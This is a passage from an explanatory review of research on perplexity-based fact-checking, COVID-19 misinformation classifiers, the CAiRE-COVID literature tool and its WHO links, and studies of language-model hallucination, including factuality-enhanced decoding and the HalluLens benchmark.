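A true claim can also have high perplexity because of how it is written. One true PolitiFact claim about a company hired for COVID-19 testing had extremely high perplexity. It misspells the company's name and ends with a sarcastic remark. Lee and colleagues suggested that future work separate perplexity as a measure of sentence quality from perplexity as a sign of falsehood.

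Other researchers use perplexity because it responds to wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use it to measure how much a statement differs from a model's training data. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they confirmed that perplexity closely tracks how often a statement's word sequences occur in that data. They then raised the perplexity of statements by adding typos or rearranging words, without changing whether they were true. As perplexity rose, more sophisticated methods of separating true from false statements, including classifiers that use the model's internal activity, also did worse.

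Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested something close to the separation that the Hong Kong group had called for. They compute the probability of a claim twice, once after a prompt that describes a factual statement and once after a prompt that describes a false one. The score is the difference between the logarithms:

score = log P(claim | "factual" prompt) − log P(claim | "false" prompt)

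A misspelling or a rare name should lower both probabilities by a similar amount, so its effect largely cancels out.

The researchers tested 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters on short statements in eight languages, without giving the models evidence. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

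| Method | English | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Difference between the two prompts | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Asking whether the claim is true | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Perplexity carries some information about whether a claim is true, even in recent models. Subtracting the effect of wording helps only modestly, and asking the model directly works about as well. In Hindi, perplexity scored only 0.56.

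### An independent comparison

At least one outside study has tested the Hong Kong method. *Aggregating Pairwise Semantic Differences for Few-Shot Claim Veracity Classification* (Zeng and Zubiaga, 2022) compared it with a method called SEED on the Hong Kong group's own FEVER data. SEED represents claims and evidence as lists of numbers and averages the differences between them for each label. It then gives a new claim the label whose average is closest to the claim's own difference from its evidence.

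Perplexity was 57% to 59% accurate with almost any number of examples. SEED overtook it with 10 examples per label, and a fine-tuned BERT-large overtook it with 40. With 100 per label, BERT-large reached 69.4%.

This comparison is unfair to perplexity in one respect. Zeng and Zubiaga used only BERT to compute it, and BERT's version of the score is an approximation, made by hiding each word in turn. The Hong Kong group had also got about 57% from BERT, but 67.5% from GPT-2 base and 73.7% from GPT-2 XL, using only 50 examples in total. These are still the better results when labels are that scarce. With a few hundred labels, the case for perplexity is much weaker. (Zeng and Zubiaga also describe the threshold the wrong way round, with high perplexity meaning "supported". Since their scores match the original ones, this is probably a slip in the text.)

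### Fluent falsehoods

In 2020, people wrote most misinformation themselves, often clumsily. A language model can now rewrite misinformation in fluent prose, which tends to have low perplexity.

In *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) compared real and fake celebrity news. Among articles written by people, the fake ones had higher perplexity, as the Hong Kong group would have predicted. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 produce new versions of the fake stories. These versions had lower perplexity than real news, and their perplexity fell further when the models had more freedom in writing them. A perplexity threshold that separated real from fake among the human-written articles would therefore accept many of the generated fakes as real.

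Hu and colleagues measured perplexity without supplying evidence, so this was not a full test of the method. Good evidence might restore some of the difference, but the PolitiFact results give little reason to expect this.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when nobody intends to deceive. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) tested generated texts about scientific topics and found no correlation between a text's perplexity and its factual accuracy.

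People have trouble spotting rewritten falsehoods too. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked ten people to judge news items by reading them. On average, the readers spotted 40.7% of the false items written by people, but only 24.2% of those that ChatGPT had rewritten to be more convincing.

### Ranking claims for human checkers

Lee and colleagues also suggest a more modest use, in which a program could sort claims by perplexity and send the highest-scoring ones to human fact-checkers first. This needs no threshold, and a person still gives each verdict.

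They measured the share of unsupported claims among the first k in the list. On both COVID-19 sets, it was over 80% for every k they tried. In the scientific set, 58.7% of all claims are unsupported, so the ranking beats a random order by at least 21 percentage points. In the PolitiFact set, 77.4% are unsupported, so the minimum gain is only about three points.

PolitiFact's journalists had also already chosen those 340 claims as worth checking. The harder task for fact-checkers is making that choice, when most incoming claims may be true or trivial, and neither paper tests the ranking on unfiltered claims like these. Sarcastic or misspelt true claims would tend to rank near the top, and well-written false ones near the bottom.

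## Could these systems be trusted in public use?

A fact-checker in public use has to judge claims unlike those in its training data. In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021) measured how much this can matter. They trained classifiers on 6,420 posts and articles about the pandemic, then tested them on more items from the same collection and on tweets that other researchers had gathered and labelled.

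The best classifier on the familiar collection, a version of RoBERTa, had a weighted F1 score of 98.13% there but only 33.65% on the new tweets. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two labels in proportion to how common each label is.

The high score is less impressive because a much simpler classifier based on word counts reached 93.32%. The most frequent words in the true posts included "cases", "tests", "deaths" and "total", which suggests that many of them reported official statistics. Most tweets don't read like that, which may be why the classifier called so many of the new ones fake. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 165 of 200 test tweets, of which only 28 were false.

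Bang and colleagues then looked for the training examples that helped most. For each example, they switched off a different random half of the weights in the network's last layer, so that only the other half learned from it. Afterwards they could compare the two halves on a new post:

influence = error of the half that never saw the example − error of the half that did

A positive number means the example helped. The researchers added up these numbers over validation posts from both collections, kept the 64 most helpful examples and trained a new classifier on those alone.

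This raised the score on the new tweets to 54.33%, with an accuracy of 61.1%. But 172 of the 200 tweets were true, so a program that always answered "real" would be 86% accurate and have a weighted F1 of about 80%. Training on 64 random examples gave a score of 45.45%, so more than half of the improvement came from using less data. The selection also relied on 60 labelled tweets from the new collection, which a fact-checker would not have at the start of a new crisis. The score on the familiar collection fell to 87.69%.

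### Two other attempts to handle new rumours

In *On Unifying Misinformation Detection*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2021) trained one model, UnifiedM2, to detect biased sentences, fake news articles, false rumours and clickbait headlines. They hoped that learning these related tasks together would help it handle new material. UnifiedM2 was 64.74% accurate on rumours about events absent from its training, compared with 48.30% and 39.60% for two earlier systems, but its macro-F1 was only 44.74%, slightly below the 46.60% of one of those systems. With 50 labelled examples, it reached a macro-F1 of 59.7% at detecting false tweets about COVID-19.

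*Dynamically Addressing Unseen Rumor via Continual Learning*, by Lee, Madotto and colleagues (2021), takes the opposite approach and keeps retraining the classifier as events occur. A network tends to forget old events as it learns new ones, and after nine events an ordinary BERT classifier averaged only 33.8% accuracy. Lee and colleagues raised the average to 75.7% by mixing some old examples into each round of training and putting the event's name before each rumour. The event names may have given away many of the answers, though. For example, all 14 rumours about one event were false, and 266 of the 284 about another were unverified. By the paper's counts, a program that used only the event's name and gave that event's most common label would score about 79%. The method also needs labelled rumours from every new event, so it can't help in an event's first hours.

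### CAiRE-COVID

The group also built a tool that people could use, CAiRE-COVID. It supplied evidence for the perplexity method, but its main purpose was to answer medical researchers' questions about the coronavirus. It drew on a public collection of scientific articles, which had grown to over 158,000 when Su, Xu and colleagues (2020) described it in *CAiRE-COVID*.

The system searches the articles paragraph by paragraph for text that matches the question. Two question-answering models, one of them specialised in biomedical text, then mark the likely answers. The system reorders the paragraphs according to the models' confidence and the keywords each paragraph shares with the question. Finally, it offers an extractive summary, which copies three relevant sentences from the articles, and an abstractive summary, which a text-generating model called BART writes in new wording.

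CAiRE-COVID won one of the ten tasks in a competition judged by medical experts on the data science site Kaggle. The group put the system online and released its code. In a separate test on 124 pairs of questions and articles, the system ranked a correct sentence first for only 19.2% of the questions when they were written as full sentences, so users had good reason to read beyond the top result.

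The generated summaries could also mislead readers by leaving out caveats. Su and colleagues give an example in which the system was asked about risk factors for COVID-19. One article reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had suggested, "despite the lack of evidence", that epilepsy, among other conditions, might be a risk factor. The extractive summary kept that caveat, but the abstractive summary repeated the suggestion without it, so a doctor who read only the abstractive summary would not know how weak the evidence was.

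The researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a summary written by a person, so a five-word omission like this one would barely change the score. They also had to use texts on other subjects, because no suitable COVID-19 dataset existed.

### Did the World Health Organization use it?

In 2019 Fung met Oliver Morgan, a director at the World Health Organization (WHO), and they discussed using language technology to detect epidemics. A year later, HKUST's *AI Guru Contributing to Public Health* reported that their teams were developing question-answering and summarisation tools together. The tools were for Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO-led system that monitors online news and other public sources for health threats. Fung said the group's tool would eventually go on the EIOS website, where health ministries and disease control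 centres could use it.

This probably never happened. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed EIOS with the WHO. Its 2022 poster, *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)*, describes experimental misinformation detection based on an article's style and tone, but credits a collaboration with the WHO and Amazon Web Services. Slides by Morgan (2025) still listed summarisation and semantic search, which looks for meaning rather than exact words, among the advances for the next generation of the system.

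WHO's *Collaboration* page lists WHO's own IT teams as collaborators on summarisation and the company Adappt on semantic search, but does not mention HKUST. The page also refers to pilot projects on misinformation without naming the partners, so the HKUST group may still have contributed. The new version of EIOS officially launched on 13 October 2025, according to the EIOS Newsletter, and WHO planned to add its advanced AI features in later releases.

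### Flagging claims or removing them

HKUST's article also presents the group's "debunker", the perplexity method, as a way of flagging claims for human verification, though this is the article's wording rather than Fung's. Her direct remarks are mostly about openness. She praised the project for its "open search, open database, and open collaborative research", and said the challenge was to keep improving accuracy and coverage as the literature grew. Openness lets other researchers find a tool's faults, but a health ministry would also need to know how often the tool is wrong.

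The intended use varies between papers. Bang and colleagues wanted to help human fact-checkers keep up with the volume of misinformation. The UnifiedM2 paper gives the wish to "take down misinformation in real time" as one reason for its experiments.

A classifier's mistakes do more harm when a platform removes flagged tweets automatically than when people check them first. If a platform had removed every tweet flagged by the classifier that scored 98.13% on familiar data, it would have deleted about 137 of the 172 true tweets in the new test set. If people had checked the flags first, those tweets would have stayed up, but the checkers would still have had to read about 165 of the 200 tweets, so the classifier would have saved them very little work.

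In its article, HKUST says the team had "successfully" used its system to debunk COVID-19 myths. The team's experiments used claims that fact-checkers and health bodies had already judged. None of the group's papers on detection reports a trial in which working fact-checkers used a tool and became faster or more accurate. The Kaggle judges did assess CAiRE-COVID's answers, but they were evaluating how it searched scientific literature, not how it debunked claims.

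### From other people's claims to the model's own

The epilepsy summary was an early example of a problem that soon became central to the group's work. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on false and unsupported output in summarisation, translation, dialogue and other tasks. They defined hallucination as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and distinguished two types.

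An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is one the source neither supports nor contradicts, much like an NEI claim in FEVER, so it may be true. The survey therefore separates faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world).

The epilepsy summary does not fit either type of hallucination well. Its sentence about epilepsy doesn't contradict the article or add information to it, and misleads only because of what it omits. A system could avoid both types and still give a doctor the wrong impression.

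Ji and colleagues warn that hallucinations could endanger patients, for instance if a translation program invented instructions for taking a medicine. They also argue that the usual measures, such as ROUGE, are a poor safeguard. They cite earlier work in which 25% of the summaries from leading systems contained hallucinations, although researchers had evaluated those systems with such measures.

Entailment models, which the group had used for fact-checking, can also detect hallucinations, but they miss some. Given the premise "Putin is president", such a model might accept "Putin is U.S. president", although the premise doesn't mention the United States. The survey found that researchers still relied heavily on human judges because of such errors.

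Some hallucinations come from the training data. One dataset is used to train models to write a biography's opening sentence from a Wikipedia infobox, but 62% of the real opening sentences contain facts that the infobox lacks. A model trained on such examples learns to add unsupported details. Other causes include random word choice and a tendency to rely on what the model learned in training over the input text.

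### Making a model more factual

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce false output without giving the model any documents to consult. Lee did this work as an intern at NVIDIA. The researchers argue that developers need to address false output to deploy language models safely in uses such as dialogue. They tested only the models' text, not a product with users.

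FEVER was useful again here, because it links claims to the relevant Wikipedia pages. The researchers used it to build about 16,000 prompts, some true and some false, and had models continue them. Their main measure was

named-entity error = names in the continuation that are missing from the Wikipedia page / all names in the continuation

"Names" here includes dates and places. For example, when a model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, the wrong name counted as an error.

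The measure is easy to compute but crude. If a model gives the wrong year for Barack Obama's birth, the measure misses the error if that year appears anywhere on his page. It also counts a true statement as an error if the statement mentions someone the page doesn't. Partial matches count too, so "Michelle Obama" could pass because the page contains "Obama".

Lee and colleagues compared the measure with human judgements of 200 continuations. The correlation was −0.77 with the judgements of an expert, who was one of the paper's own authors, and −0.46 with a majority vote of that expert and two crowd workers. (It is negative because more errors should mean less factual text.)

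The researchers first changed how the model chooses words. In ordinary nucleus sampling, it picks at random from the most probable words, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a fixed share p, such as 0.9. Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. After "Samuel Witwer's father is", many continuations are grammatical but few are true. Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore reduces the share with each word:

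pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the word's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the share shrinks, and ω is a minimum. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the share is 0.9 for the first word, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 at the start of the next sentence. (Strictly, the model counts tokens, which can be parts of words.)

The researchers also changed the training. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on more Wikipedia text did not help by itself, as its error was 52.4% before and 52.5% after. One reason may be that a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" provides little information when "he" is not identified. To fix this, they put the page title before every sentence. They also ignored the model's prediction errors in the first half of each sentence, so that it learned only from the second half, where mistakes are more likely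 to be factual.

For the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, the changes reduced the error after true prompts from 33.3% to 14.5%:

| Training and word choice | Named-entity error | Continuations that follow from Wikipedia | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nucleus sampling | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 |
| Original, most probable word every time | 20.9% | 31.9% | 0.08 |
| New training, nucleus sampling | 18.3% | 19.3% | 0.68 |
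| New training, factual-nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 25.5% | 0.33 |

The third column shows whether an entailment model classified each continuation as following from a Wikipedia sentence. Diversity measures how much the wording varies between continuations of the same prompt.

The comparison with 33.3% favors the new method, because the original model's error falls to 20.9% if it always chooses the most probable word. That setting also does best on the entailment measure, but the model often gets stuck repeating itself, which almost never happens with the new method. Most of the improvement from 33.3% comes from the training. The new sampling rule reduces the error by only another four points and halves the diversity.

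At best, only a quarter of the continuations follow from the Wikipedia sentences. The rest are not necessarily false, since the measure also rejects statements those sentences do not address. A low named-entity error also doesn't mean a model corrects its users. When a false prompt stated that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer, the improved model continued with sensible remarks about cancer treatment and did not dispute the claim.

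### HalluLens

Bang, Ji and Fung returned to the subject in 2025 with researchers at Meta. Because chatbots often answer without a source text, *HalluLens* redefines an extrinsic hallucination as an answer that is inconsistent with the model's training data. If a model trained until September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination by this definition. The distinction is useful to developers, because teaching a model to admit ignorance and giving it newer information are different tasks. But both kinds of error give the public a false answer, so a low hallucination rate is not enough to make a chatbot a good fact-checker.

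One of the three new HalluLens tests generates 5,000 fresh questions from Wikipedia each time it is run, so that developers cannot train a model on the answers. Another uses questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, to check whether the model makes up details. Other researchers have begun to use the tests, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses all three.

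The 2025 results cover 13 models, all now old, but they illustrate a choice that anyone offering such a system to the public has to make. On the Wikipedia questions, some models often declined to answer, while others nearly always tried:

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
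| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | 12.7% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but it also gave a wrong answer to about 43% of all questions, compared with about 12% for Llama 3.1 405B. Which model is better depends on what users do next. Someone who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but someone who gets a confident wrong answer may see no need to. Caution did not guarantee accuracy. The smallest Llama model declined most questions and still got nearly half of the rest wrong.
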